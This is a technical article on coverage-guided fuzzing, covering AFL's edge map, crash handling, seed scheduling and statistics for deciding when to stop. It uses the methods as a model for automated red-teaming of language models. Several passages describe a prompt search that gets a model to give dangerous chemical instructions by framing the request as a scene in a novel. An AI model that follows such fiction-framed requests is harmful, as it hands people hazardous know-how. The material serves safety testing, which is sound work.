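# Coverage-guided fuzzing and crash deduplication as a precedent for finding varied failures in neural networks

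## What a fuzzer does and why one bug produces many crashes

Fuzzing tests software using a program called a fuzzer, which generates a very large number of inputs, runs the software on each one, and records which inputs make it fail. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, a survey by Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), names Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Cisco among the companies that use fuzzing when developing their products.

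The idea of fuzzing goes back to 1988, when Barton Miller, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was connected to his university's computer over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. Noise on the line garbled his commands, and the programs receiving them crashed more often than he thought they should. He had his students write a program that generated random characters and use it to test the standard UNIX utilities. According to The Fuzzing Book, an online textbook, about a third of the utilities crashed, hung or failed in some other way.

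Fuzzers have two persistent problems. They tend to return to failures they have already found, and the thousands of failures they record often come from a few mistakes in the code. People who search neural networks for failures run into both problems, so the fuzzing literature is an obvious place to look for help. Its methods may not transfer, however, because many of them depend on things that ordinary programs have and neural networks lack.

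### The parts and the loop

The program under test is called the target. Most fuzzers start from a few sample inputs, called seeds, and mutate them, for example by flipping a bit, deleting some bytes or splicing two files together. The seeds a fuzzer holds at any moment make up its corpus. For a graphics library, the developers behind LLVM's *libFuzzer*, which comes with the Clang compiler, suggest starting with an assortment of small image files. Variety matters more than quantity. AFL is the fuzzer that researchers most often compare new ones against, and its developers see no point in giving an image library fifty different holiday photographs, since they all exercise the same code.

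A fuzzer also needs an oracle, which decides whether a run has failed. The simplest oracle is the operating system's report that the target crashed, but almost any automatic check will work. AFL's users have found bugs by programming the target to crash whenever two arithmetic libraries return different results for the same calculation, or whenever compressing and then decompressing a file doesn't reproduce the original.

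Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, describe a single loop that most modern fuzzers follow:

1. Choose an input from the corpus.
2. Mutate it.
3. Run the target on the result and record what happens.
4. If what happened is "interesting", keep the mutated input in the corpus.

The fuzzer repeats this until it reaches some goal or runs out of time. By default libFuzzer stops at the first crash, while AFL continues and collects more. The loop leaves several things undefined, most importantly what counts as "interesting". AFL++, AFL's successor, first trims the chosen input to the smallest size that leaves the target's measured behaviour unchanged. It then mutates that input many times and keeps any version that produces a step in the program's execution it has not recorded before, as AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* explains.

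The inputs a fuzzer selects as interesting depend on what it can observe. A black-box fuzzer observes only the target's inputs and outputs, or, in Klees and colleagues' account, only whether the program crashed. A grey-box fuzzer also collects information that takes little computation to gather during the run, such as which branches the program took. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic, for instance to work out which input would satisfy a particular condition, and this makes it much slower. These classes are still in use. *Stateful Embedded Fuzzing with Peripheral-Accurate SystemC Virtual Prototypes* (2026) uses all three, and recommends grey-box fuzzing for large and complex programs because it covers more code than black-box fuzzing and takes less computation than full analysis. The boundaries between the classes are not sharp, and Manès and colleagues had to use their judgement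 in placing some fuzzers.

### Edges, crashes and sanitizers in one short program

The C function below, which adapts an example from The Fuzzing Book, reads the name of a weekday and prints it.

```c
void read_day(char *input) {
    char weekday[9];          // 8 characters and a closing zero byte
    if (input[0] == '#')
        input = input + 1;    // skip a leading '#'
    strcpy(weekday, input);   // copy the rest
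    puts(weekday);            // print it
}
```

The function has three blocks, which are stretches of code that always run from start to finish. Block A tests the first character, block B skips the "#", and block C copies and prints. With the input "#Monday", the program runs A, B and C, and with "Monday" it goes from A straight to C.

Suppose the fuzzer tries "#Monday" first. That run reaches every block, so if the fuzzer records only blocks, "Monday" will add nothing new. But "Monday" takes a new jump, from A to C. Edge coverage records which jumps between blocks a run took, so a fuzzer that uses it will save "Monday" to its corpus. The compiler inserts a small piece of code on each jump to make this record. The manual for LLVM's *SanitizerCoverage*, the tool that does this for libFuzzer, explains edge coverage with a function of the same shape.

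The function also contains a mistake. The array `weekday` has room for nine bytes, and `strcpy` copies its input without checking that it fits. "Monday" fits, but "Wednesday" needs ten bytes, nine for its letters and one for the closing zero, so the last byte overwrites whatever is next in memory. This is called a buffer overflow. One extra byte may do no visible harm, but an input of two hundred characters overwrites far more, usually including the address the function should return to when it finishes. The program then crashes, meaning it does something it cannot recover from and the operating system ends it. An input that makes the target crash is called a crashing input.

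A fuzzer that detects only crashes may well miss the error caused by "Wednesday" being too long. Sanitizers can catch such errors. A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler builds into a program, which stop the program and write a report as soon as a certain type of error occurs. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* covers memory errors and makes the program run about half as fast. It stops at the first error it detects because memory is unreliable from then on, and later reports might be misleading. With these checks, "Wednesday" also makes the program fail, and Klees and colleagues, like most people who fuzz, count a sanitizer's report as a crash.

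The error report includes a stack trace, which lists the function calls that were active when the error occurred, usually with the file and line of each. In an example from The Fuzzing Book, a small program reads position 110 of a 100-byte array. AddressSanitizer reports the line responsible and places the address ten bytes past the end of the array.

Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, shows why such checks matter. It let an attacker read a server's private memory by sending a malformed request. The attack left no trace, and the flaw went unnoticed for years. According to The Fuzzing Book, researchers at Google and the security company Codenomicon found it by compiling OpenSSL with a memory sanitizer and fuzzing it.

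### One length check, trillions of crashing inputs

The weekday function has one mistake in it. The number of inputs that trigger the mistake is another matter. There are more than five trillion strings of exactly nine lower-case letters, and every one of them overflows the array. So does nearly everything longer. The simple fuzzer in The Fuzzing Book picks a random length from 0 to 100 characters, and about nine in ten of its inputs would be too long. One added line, just above the `strcpy`, deals with all of them:

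```c
if (strlen(input) > 8) return;
```

Klees and colleagues use this kind of repair to define a bug. A fix seldom applies to only one input; a length check, for example, works for every input that is too long. If two inputs crash the target and a single fix stops both crashes, the inputs reveal the same bug. In *Semantic Crash Bucketing*, van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues (2018) put the same idea in symbols. Let $P$ be the target and $T_i(P)$ the target after a correct fix for bug $i$. An input that crashes $P$ belongs to bug $i$ exactly when it does not crash $T_i(P)$.

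The definition fails without that last condition. A developer could stop every crash in a program by inserting `exit(0)` as its first instruction, which makes it quit immediately, and all its bugs would then count as one. The fix therefore has to be minimal, but people can disagree about what is minimal, which is partly why Klees and colleagues call it subjective what makes a bug distinct. A single input can also trigger two bugs at once, so that neither fix alone stops the crash. Van Tonder and colleagues set this case aside because, they say, the inputs fuzzers generate typically trigger only one bug.

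In practice, the definition gives an answer only once somebody has written the fix, but the person facing a folder of crashes wants to know how many bugs there are before fixing any of them. Grouping crashes by the route each input took through the program can count one bug several times. A long input with a leading "#" and a long input without one take different edges through the weekday function and end in the same overflow. Van Tonder and colleagues describe a real example in the database SQLite, where the code ignored an error that came up while it was processing a query. Small changes to a crashing query could send SQLite through a different sequence of branches and still trigger the bug, which the developers fixed by checking one return value.

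### Where the search and the readers get stuck

Changing any one letter of a two-hundred-letter input that triggers an overflow won't stop the crash, and deleting a hundred letters almost certainly won't either. If a fuzzer counts a run as interesting only when the target crashes, it adds the first such input to its corpus, then adds most of that input's mutations because they crash too. Before long, nearly everything it chooses to mutate descends from one crash. It discards any input that doesn't crash, even one that gets halfway to a different bug. Each crash also ends the run, so any code that would have executed after the overflow stays untested on those inputs.

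AFL's "crash exploration" mode does almost exactly this on purpose. The user supplies a crashing input, and the fuzzer rejects every mutation that does not crash or that leaves the program's path unchanged. This produces a small set of variants on the known crash, which an analyst can use to judge how much control an attacker would have over it. The mode is useful for studying one crash but is a poor way to find the next bug. An ordinary search with the same reward would also tend to produce variants of a crash it had already found. How badly the search would suffer depends on the target, particularly on how easy the first bug is to trigger.

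The other problem is that experts have to read the results, and their time is scarcer than computer time. Triage is the sorting, grouping and ranking of failures before anyone fixes them, and deduplication is the part of triage that removes repeats. van Tonder and colleagues note that fuzzers often generate thousands of crashing inputs for the same bug, far too many for anyone to inspect by hand. Repeats also hide rarer bugs, which can be just as serious. In one program that Klees and colleagues fuzzed, one bug produced 31,000 crashing inputs and another produced only two, so anyone opening inputs at random would probably have opened thousands from the first bug before finding one from the second.

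### The same two problems in a neural network

A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a large set of numbers that training has adjusted, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a language model will ever give usable instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A search program writes prompts, and an automatic judge scores the answers. Eventually a prompt works by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. The same prompt will probably work again with the characters renamed and the scene moved to another city. A search rewarded only for success will keep renaming characters, for the same reason that a fuzzer keeps changing letters in an input that is already too long.

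The tester is also limited by expert time. Only a chemist can judge whether the instructions would work, and a chemist with one afternoon may spend it reviewing two hundred versions of the same scene. A different failure, perhaps one that occurs only late in a long task, might appear once among the results, or the search might never have reached it.

Fuzzers already work with custom oracles, and a chemist's verdict is also an oracle, though a slow and expensive one. The lack of a crash is therefore not the main obstacle to borrowing from fuzzing. The main obstacle is that the tester lacks three other things, each of which some part of the method depends on.

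A fuzzer relies on code branches that reflect a program's behaviour. The weekday function takes a different edge when its input begins with "#", so a fuzzer can use the edges to learn something about what the program did. A neural network puts nearly every input through the same sequence of multiplications and additions, and only the numbers differ. Edge coverage of the code that runs the network would therefore look much the same for a harmless answer and a dangerous one. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input has activated above a threshold.

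The tester also has no stack trace. When a sanitizer stops a program, it reports the place in the code, and two crashes at the same place may be the same bug. A model that gives dangerous instructions returns them through the same function calls as any other answer, without crashing.

Neural networks also lack an equivalent of a patch that removes a single failure. The length check removes one bug and leaves the rest of the program unchanged, so two crashes with the same fix can be counted as the same bug. Developers can train a network further, but this may change many behaviours at once. They can also put a filter in front of it, but the filter may block two failures without addressing the cause of either, just as `exit(0)` can prevent an overflow without fixing it.

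## Rewarding new program behaviour instead of new crashes

A fuzzer can avoid collecting variants of one crash by choosing seeds that produce new program behaviour rather than crashes. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) keeps an input if it makes the program take a jump between blocks of code that no earlier run has taken, or take a familiar jump a clearly different number of times. It does not add an input to its corpus for causing a crash. *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* (Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, 2022) points out that AFL was not the first fuzzer to use coverage as feedback. Still, much of the research on fuzzing since Michał Zalewski released AFL in 2013 has consisted of improving it.

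AFL++'s *Technical Details* preserves Zalewski's description of the mechanism. AFL++'s developers have marked the document as outdated and replaced several of the parts it describes, but AFL++ still uses the same basic rule.

### Recording a run

When the compiler builds the target, it gives every block a random number as a label. It also inserts a few instructions into each block, equivalent to these:

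```c
current = 40213;             // this block's label, fixed at compile time
map[current ^ previous]++;   // count the jump that led here
previous = current >> 1;     // remember this block for the next jump
```

The `map` is memory that the target and the fuzzer share. It has 65,536 slots, each a one-byte counter. The symbol `^` means exclusive-or, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The second line combines the labels of the last two blocks into a number and adds 1 to the slot with that number.

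The weekday function from the previous section has three blocks, A, B and C. Suppose that their labels have only four binary digits, with A = 1100, B = 1001 and C = 0011, and that the map has 16 slots. The jumps inside the function then use these slots:

| Jump | Label of the new block | Previous label, shifted | Slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1001 | 0110 | 1111 (15) |
| B to C | 0011 | 0100 | 0111 (7) |
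| A to C | 0011 | 0110 | 0101 (5) |

"#Monday" adds one to slots 15 and 7, while "Monday" adds one to slot 5.

The shift in the third line moves every digit one place to the right and drops the last. AFL needs it because exclusive-or gives the same result in either order. Without the shift, a jump from A to B and a jump from B to A would both use slot 5, and every block that jumps back to itself would use slot 0. With it, the jump from B to A uses slot 8. AFL seems to have gained the shift after its first year, since the code in Zalewski's (2014) post to AFL's mailing list, *implementation porn for the morbidly curious*, does not have it.

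### The test for something new

After each run, the fuzzer replaces every count with one of eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. If a block runs twice instead of once, its count moves to a new range, but the count for a loop that repeats 48 times instead of 47 stays in the same range.

AFL then checks a second table, which records every range each slot has reached in earlier runs. If the latest run put any slot into a range that is new for that slot, AFL saves the input to the corpus and updates the table. Otherwise it throws the input away.

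There are eight ranges so that one byte, which has eight bits, can hold a separate mark for each. In *afl fuzz bitmap*, a source file that Zalewski wrote and the AFL++ team now maintains, each byte of the second table starts as eight ones, and the code changes a one to a zero for each range that turns up. Checking a slot takes a single operation on two bytes, and the code checks eight slots at a time. The check must be fast because it follows every run, and AFL++'s developers want at least 500 runs a second.

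The rule ignores the order in which jumps happen. Zalewski's notes give the example of a run through blocks A, B, C, D and E, followed by a run through A, B, C, A and E. The second run is new because it jumps from C to A and from A to E. A third run that loops through A, B and C three times before continuing to D and E takes a very different route but makes no new jumps. AFL would keep this input only because three passes fall in a different count range from one. If an earlier run had looped 35 times, a run that looped 40 times would add nothing, because both counts fall in the same range.

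Recording whole routes would distinguish all of these runs, but nearly every extra pass through a loop would then look new, and the corpus would fill up with near-copies. Even with only eight ranges for counts, AFL keeps most of its inputs because they changed a count. According to AFL++'s published notes, a typical corpus grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs, of which only 10–30% took a new jump and the rest changed a count.

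### Finding four bytes one at a time

Consider a program that crashes on purpose when its input begins with "salt":

```c
if (input[0] == 's')
    if (input[1] == 'a')
        if (input[2] == 'l')
            if (input[3] == 't')
                abort();
```

A byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four at random needs $256^4$ tries on average, or about 4.3 billion.

Now suppose that the fuzzer starts with "0000", changes one randomly chosen byte to a random value on each try, and keeps any input that takes a new edge. When it happens to produce "s000", the program gets past the first check and takes an edge it has not taken before. The fuzzer keeps this input and mutates it next. The chance of picking the right position is 1/4 and the chance of picking the right value is 1/256, so each step takes 1,024 tries on average. Four steps take

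$$4 \times (4 \times 256) = 4{,}096$$

tries. At 1,000 runs a second, blind guessing would take about 50 days and the fuzzer with feedback about four seconds.

The search is shorter only if the program checks the bytes separately. If it compares all four in one operation, "s000" takes the same edges as "0000", so the fuzzer doesn't keep it. This is a common reason for searches to stall.

Zalewski measured the effect on a real program, GNU `patch`, which applies a list of changes to a text file. He started from a dummy text file and ran AFL through its queue of seeds once under each form of guidance. The longer blind session had about as many rounds of testing as the guided ones.

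| Guidance | Edges reached | Most advanced input |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting file) | 163 | – |
| Blind, one round | 205 | First 2 bytes of one patch format |
| Blind, longer session | 265 | First 4 bytes of another format |
| New blocks | 1,130 | An almost valid patch |
| New edges | 2,070 | A valid patch with one change |
| New edges and counts | 2,597 | A valid patch with four changes |

These results come from single sessions that AFL's author ran on one program, so the differences between the bottom three rows may not hold elsewhere. The gap between blind and guided fuzzing is much larger and has the same cause as in the four-byte program. A fuzzer without feedback might produce the first few bytes of a valid patch many times, but it has no signal that would make it keep them.

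### What happens to an input that crashes

AFL stores its corpus in a folder named `queue` and crashing inputs in another named `crashes`. In ordinary fuzzing, it mutates only the inputs in `queue`. Before adding an input to the corpus, AFL's code checks that the run ended in the way specified by a setting called `crash_mode`. This setting normally specifies a run without a fault, so an input that crashed the target cannot join the corpus, however many new edges it took.

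AFL saves some of the crashing inputs for the user. For each crash, it ignores how many times the run took each edge and compares the edges taken with a table that covers only crashes. If the run took an edge that no earlier crash had taken, AFL writes the input to the `crashes` directory. This check is also AFL's first, rough attempt at telling bugs apart. AFL keeps separate tables for ordinary runs, crashes and hangs, which are runs that exceed the time limit.

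Because the tables are separate, an edge that only crashing runs have taken still counts as unexplored, and the first input to take it safely will join the corpus.

In the "salt" program, the fuzzer saves "salt" under `crashes` and keeps "sal0" in the corpus. It then keeps mutating "sal0", and about one in 1,024 mutations will produce "salt" and crash the program again. AFL counts each repeat and discards it. It has no way to avoid a crash it has already found, so an easy bug can still waste much of its time. But the repeats do not become seeds, so they cannot gradually fill the corpus.

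Under this policy, AFL will not use a crashing input as a starting point, even though it might have been a good one for finding a different bug. The fuzzer also cannot begin if every seed crashes. AFL++'s *Changelog* quotes the error message for this case, a request for at least one valid seed "that does not crash".

The option `-C` turns on crash exploration mode. It sets `crash_mode` to the value for a crash, so the same line of code now admits only crashing inputs. Zalewski says the mode is otherwise the same as normal fuzzing. The option therefore determines whether the search spreads through the program or stays near a known failure.

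The tester from the previous section, who is looking for prompts that make a language model give dangerous instructions, faces the same choice. A search that followed AFL's normal mode would set aside the prompt about a scene in a novel once it had worked, and continue from failed prompts that had drawn a new kind of response. A search that keeps its successful prompts as seeds is closer to AFL's crash exploration mode.

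### Tests of AFL's design choices

Many fuzzers copied AFL's design before anyone had tested its parts separately. Fioraldi and colleagues identified nine of AFL's features to test, changing one at a time, and their 2022 report gives results for the first two. They used FuzzBench, a service for comparing fuzzers, with 25 programs that contain known bugs. They ran each version of AFL 20 times on each program, for 23 hours per run.

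Their first experiment removed the counts, so that AFL kept an input only if it took a new edge. On average this version found more bugs, though they had expected it to do worse. On a scale where 100 would mean the best result on every program, the version without counts scored 88.1 and the original scored 74.4. The original did better on six programs, two of them by a statistically significant margin, and the version without counts did better on five, four of them by a significant margin. On another set of 22 programs, scored by code coverage, the original was slightly ahead, with 99.6 against 98.0.

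Fioraldi and colleagues explain that counts can turn one edge into as many as eight discoveries. The corpus then fills with similar inputs, and the fuzzer spends time mutating them instead of inputs close to unexplored code. In other programs, though, reaching the bug depends on how many times a loop runs. Fioraldi and colleagues recommend letting users turn counts off and, when several fuzzers run in parallel, including one that does not use them.

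The second experiment tested keeping any input that produces new behaviour. The alternative is to score each input and keep it only if it beats the best score so far. The researchers used a simplified version of the scoring formula from VUzzer, an academic fuzzer. The score rises with the number of blocks a run executes and how often it executes them.

| Rule for keeping an input | Average score for bugs found |
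|---|---|
| Anything new (original AFL) | 83.3 |
| Anything new, or a record score | 83.1 |
| Record score only | 70.2 |

Adding the score to AFL's rule made almost no difference, and relying on the score alone did considerable harm. Zalewski similarly reports in his notes that older fuzzers that evolved a single input to cover as much code as possible did little better than blind fuzzing in his tests. An input with a lower score may be the only one that has reached some part of the program, and a fuzzer that keeps only inputs that set a new high score will lose it. A prompt search that keeps only the prompts a judge scores highest runs the same risk.

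The score-only version still did better on four of the 25 programs, each time by a statistically significant margin. On one of them, the interpreter for the programming language PHP, it behaved much like a black-box fuzzer and reached almost no code beyond what its starting files already covered, yet it found more bugs. Fioraldi and colleagues suggest that the bugs were in the code the starting files reached, behind conditions that take many attempts to satisfy, while the other two versions had moved on to the rest of a very large program. When failures are close to the starting inputs, rewarding novelty can draw too many attempts away from them.

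### When two edges share a slot

The labels are random, so two different edges can get the same slot number. If the fuzzer has already recorded one of them, it may miss the other and discard an input that reached new code.

The expected loss follows from the size of the map. If $n$ edges fall at random into $m$ slots, they will occupy about $m(1 - e^{-n/m})$ of them, and the share of edges that add no slot of their own is

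$$1 - \frac{m}{n}\left(1 - e^{-n/m}\right).$$

With AFL's 65,536 slots, this comes to about 7% for a program with 10,000 edges and 30% for one with 50,000, as in the table in Zalewski's notes. He chose this size because most of the programs he had in mind contained between 2,000 and 10,000 discoverable branch points, and because a small map fits in the processor's fast memory.

Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *CollAFL*, counted the edges in larger programs:

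| Program | Edges | Edges without a slot of their own |
|---|---|---|
| tiff2pdf (image converter) | 17,603 | 12.3% |
| tcpdump (network monitor) | 32,656 | 21.2% |
| vim (text editor) | 153,689 | 61.4% |
| libtorrent (file sharing) | 260,485 | 75.3% |

The formula gives the same percentages to one decimal place. But they describe the whole program, and a fuzzer may reach only a small part of it. How full the map is affects a search directly. If earlier runs have used 29% of the slots, as on the sample screen in AFL++'s manual, a new edge with a random slot number has a 29% chance of landing on a used one. The fuzzer may still detect it, because the extra hits can push the slot's count into a new range.

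A larger map reduces collisions but takes longer to read and clear after each run. For libtorrent, Gan and colleagues found that a one-megabyte map cut the share of colliding edges from 75% to about 10% but slowed fuzzing by 30%. A four-megabyte map cut the share to 5% but slowed fuzzing by 60%.

Their own fuzzer, CollAFL, assigns the slot numbers in advance. In most programs, more than 60% of blocks can be reached directly from only one block, so the compiler can give the single edge into each of them a fixed, unused number. For the other blocks, CollAFL searches for small changes to AFL's formula that keep all the results different, and it uses a lookup table for the few where this fails. It also enlarges the map where necessary so that there are more slots than edges. This removes every collision between edges that can be identified at compile time. Edges from jumps whose destinations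 are computed only while the program runs can still collide.

In 20 trials of 60 hours on 11 programs, AFL found an average of 11.3 bugs per trial across all the programs. CollAFL raised this to 16.2 by removing collisions, and to 22.8 when it also favoured seeds whose paths passed many branches that no input had yet taken. The paper's more prominent result comes from a single 200-hour trial on 24 programs, in which AFL found 51 vulnerabilities and the two versions of CollAFL found 88 and 141. The repeated trials are better evidence because chance strongly affects what any one run finds. They show a smaller but still substantial gain.

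AFL++ has since adopted numbering without collisions. Fioraldi and colleagues trace it to version 2.66c, which also fits the size of the map to the program, and they say this makes fuzzing much faster. AFL++ also fixed a smaller flaw in the counters by making them skip zero. In AFL, a one-byte counter returns to zero after 255, so an edge that a run took exactly 256 times looks the same as one it never took.

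### Choosing which seed to mutate

A fuzzer with several thousand inputs in its corpus needs a way to divide its time among them. The 4,096 tries in the "salt" example assumed that the fuzzer always mutates its newest seed. Only the newest seed can lead to progress, and the fuzzer has one seed during the first step, two during the second, and so on. If it picks among all its seeds with equal probability, the average rises to $1{,}024 \times (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10{,}240$ tries.

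AFL goes through its corpus in order but skips most inputs. For each slot in the map, it finds the input that reaches that slot with the best combination of short running time and small size. From these inputs it builds a "favoured" set that covers everything the corpus covers, usually with a fifth to a tenth as many inputs. While any favoured inputs are waiting for their first round of mutation, AFL skips the others 99% of the time. It gives more mutations to seeds that run quickly, cover a lot of code, joined the corpus recently or descend from a long line of earlier finds.

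None of these criteria accounts for which paths the mutated inputs take. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, observed that most of the inputs AFL generates take the same few paths through the program. In the final step of the "salt" example, with four seeds, each equally likely to be picked, about 44% of the mutated inputs fail at the first check and only 6% reach the last one.

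AFLFast, the fuzzer by Böhme and colleagues, generates more mutations of seeds that take rare paths. They model fuzzing as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The states are paths, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that mutating the seed for path $i$ produces an input that takes path $j$. In the long run, the process visits each path a stable share of the time. According to Böhme and colleagues, fuzzing is considerably more efficient when the number of mutations a seed receives is inversely proportional to this share and increases each time the fuzzer picks the seed. The shares aren't known in advance, so the fuzzer has to estimate them. The AFL++ code condenses each run's edge counts into a single number and counts, for each seed, how many generated inputs have produced the same number as that seed.

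A schedule that divided its effort in inverse proportion to the frequencies above would give "sal0" about 60% of the mutations instead of 25%, and would find the last byte more than twice as fast.

In 24 hours, AFLFast exposed three previously unreported vulnerabilities that AFL missed, and it exposed six others seven times faster than AFL. This is weak evidence about a search that will run for weeks, because the advantage may not last. When Gan and colleagues ran both fuzzers for 200 hours on 11 programs, AFLFast usually led for about the first day and AFL then caught up. By the end, AFL had found an average of 2,774 paths per program and AFLFast had found 2,604. However, they ran each fuzzer only once per program at that length, and one program, the image library exiv2, accounts for more than half of the difference.

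Later fuzzers have kept AFLFast's idea and often its code. AFL++'s manual lists AFLFast's "fast" schedule as the default. LibAFL, a library of parts for building fuzzers, includes an example fuzzer with a scheduler based on AFLFast, and *PrescientFuzz* (2024) replaced that scheduler with its own. Other researchers have tried to estimate more directly what a seed might lead to. *Effective Seed Scheduling for Fuzzing with Graph Centrality Analysis* (2022) uses a map of the program's possible jumps to estimate how much new code the fuzzer could reach by mutating each seed. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) treats scheduling like the problem of a gambler who must learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. Its evaluation took 35 years of processor time and compared 11 schedulers, including six from AFLFast.

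Fuzzers still have trouble with the size of the corpus. *RandSet* (2026) measured how often AFL++ schedules only from its favoured inputs. In one-hour runs, it did so in only 1.6% of scheduling rounds on FuzzBench programs and 10.2% on a second group. In the other rounds it chose from the entire corpus, including seeds whose coverage other seeds duplicate. RandSet instead builds a small subset with the same total coverage, using some randomness in the selection, and schedules only from that subset.

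## Telling when the search has stalled and estimating what is left

A fuzzer finds new branches and bugs more and more slowly as it runs, however well it chooses its seeds. When new finds almost stop, the search has reached a plateau. It is hard to tell from the outside whether the fuzzer has reached nearly everything it can or just needs another week to find something new. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, described the decision to stop as mostly a matter of experience and guesswork, and proposed statistics that could replace some of the guessing.

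### Why discoveries slow down

Suppose a program has six bugs, and a fuzzer tests it with random inputs without learning from earlier runs. One input in 1,000 triggers the first bug, one in 10,000 triggers the second, and so on down to one in 100 million for the sixth. If a single input triggers bug $i$ with probability $p_i$, then $n$ inputs all miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. The expected number of bugs found after $n$ inputs is therefore

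$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1-p_i)^n\right].$$

| Inputs | Time at 1,000 runs a second | Bugs found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 second | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 10 seconds | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 3.7 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.8 hours | 4.7 |
| 100,000,000 | 28 hours | 5.6 |

Each tenfold increase in inputs adds about one bug. Discovery slows because the fuzzer finds the common bugs first and only the rare ones remain, not because the fuzzer gets worse. It also keeps triggering bugs it has already found. After ten million inputs, it has hit the first bug about 10,000 times and the fifth about once.

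The steady pace of one bug per tenfold increase in inputs depends on how the bugs' probabilities are spread. If each of the six bugs had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being triggered by any given input, the fuzzer would probably find all of them within 10,000 inputs and nothing after that. Only experiments can show which pattern real programs follow.

### What more machines buy

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, collected more than four years' worth of processor time from almost 300 programs:

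| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects | libFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, each with a known vulnerability | libFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for one) | 10 |

The experiments on the OSS-Fuzz programs were run without the starting files that each project supplies. With those files, many of the fuzzers had effectively stopped finding anything new soon after starting.

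Böhme and Falk simulated larger clusters by dividing the time of each discovery in their recordings by 2, 4, 8 and so on, so "twice the machines" means twice as many inputs per minute. This treats the machines as one very fast fuzzer, in which every new seed is available everywhere at once and coordination takes no time. Real clusters lose some time to coordination, so they would need more machines than the paper reports to make the same discoveries.

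Their first law is that multiplying the number of machines by a given factor adds at most a fixed number of discoveries in the same amount of time. In their example, each additional bug takes twice as many machines, so ten more bugs would take about a thousand times as many. To test the law, they fitted a straight line to the number of discoveries against the logarithm of the number of machines. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, the line accounted for 98.8% of the variation in how many runs had ended in a crash and 99.6% of the variation in edges covered. For the known vulnerabilities in the test suite, it accounted for 97–99%.

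The second law is that a user needs only twice as many machines to find the same bugs in half the time. With 512 machines, libFuzzer would need less than a minute to expose the vulnerabilities that took one machine five hours and forty minutes.

The second law follows almost automatically from the method, because dividing six hours by 512 gives 42 seconds. The first law, however, rests on observation. In this calculation, 64 machines running for 45 minutes count as one machine running for two days, so the law describes how discoveries become less frequent over a single long run.

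To illustrate the consequence, Böhme and Falk suppose that Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million and finds five critical bugs. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need at least 250 million machines to find another five in a month. This is reassuring for defenders who can outspend their attackers. It also suggests that changing the search itself, such as by adding new seeds, is better value than buying more hardware to get past a plateau.

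The AFL results fit the straight line less well. The number of seeds AFL saved followed it closely in three of the six programs and fell below it in the other three, and coverage mostly fell below it too. In the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines would have covered no more in 45 minutes than eight. But in the XML library libxml2, coverage suddenly began to grow faster. Böhme and Falk extended those runs to 90 days and found two phases, each of which fitted a straight line almost perfectly. Projecting the first phase forward would have underestimated coverage in the second.

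They explain the general pattern with the formula for $S(n)$ above. The formula describes a fuzzer that doesn't learn. AFL and libFuzzer do learn, so the evidence for them is the shape of the curves rather than a derivation.

### Estimating the chance of a discovery

The law describes an average over many programs, but a user whose search has plateaued wants to know about one particular program. Ecologists face a similar problem when they sample insects in a rain forest. They find the common species quickly, miss many of the rare ones, and need to estimate from the sample how much they have missed. Böhme proposed treating each input as a captured insect and whatever the tester is looking for, such as a branch, a path or a bug, as a species. He hypothesised that the rare species already found carry information about those still missing. If many species have appeared only once, there are probably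 others that have not appeared at all.

The simplest estimate of this kind is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised during their wartime work on German ciphers. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it by way of the Enigma machine. Let $n$ be the number of inputs run and $f_1$ the number of branches that exactly one of them has taken. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new branch is

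$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If a fuzzer has run 1,000,000 inputs and 40 branches have each appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next input reaches a new branch is 40/1,000,000, or 0.00004. The user can expect to wait about 25,000 inputs for the next discovery.

This works because any of the million inputs could have arrived last. An input chosen from them at random would then have found a new branch only if it took one that none of the other 999,999 took, which means a branch that has appeared once. If 40 different inputs took the 40 such branches, the chance of choosing one of those inputs is 40 in a million. The next input comes from the same source, so its chance of finding a new branch should be about the same.

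The calculation requires only a label for each run of the program, so it is easy to apply to a neural network. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random, sorts a model's answers into kinds, and finds 50 kinds with only one example each. About one in 20 further prompts should then produce a new kind of answer. The estimate depends on consistent sorting, since splitting one kind into several could inflate the number of kinds with only one example.

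For a fuzzer that has found no bugs, the estimate can also give a rough upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. If a new bug counts as a new species, the chance of finding one can't exceed the chance of finding any new species. In Böhme's example, a client wants the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability to be below one in 100 million, and the researcher can estimate how many more inputs that would take.

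### One new path can add hundreds of branches

The argument about setting one input aside requires each of the 40 branches to come from a different input. In real programs, several branches often come from the same input, because an input that gets past a difficult check may run hundreds of blocks for the first time.

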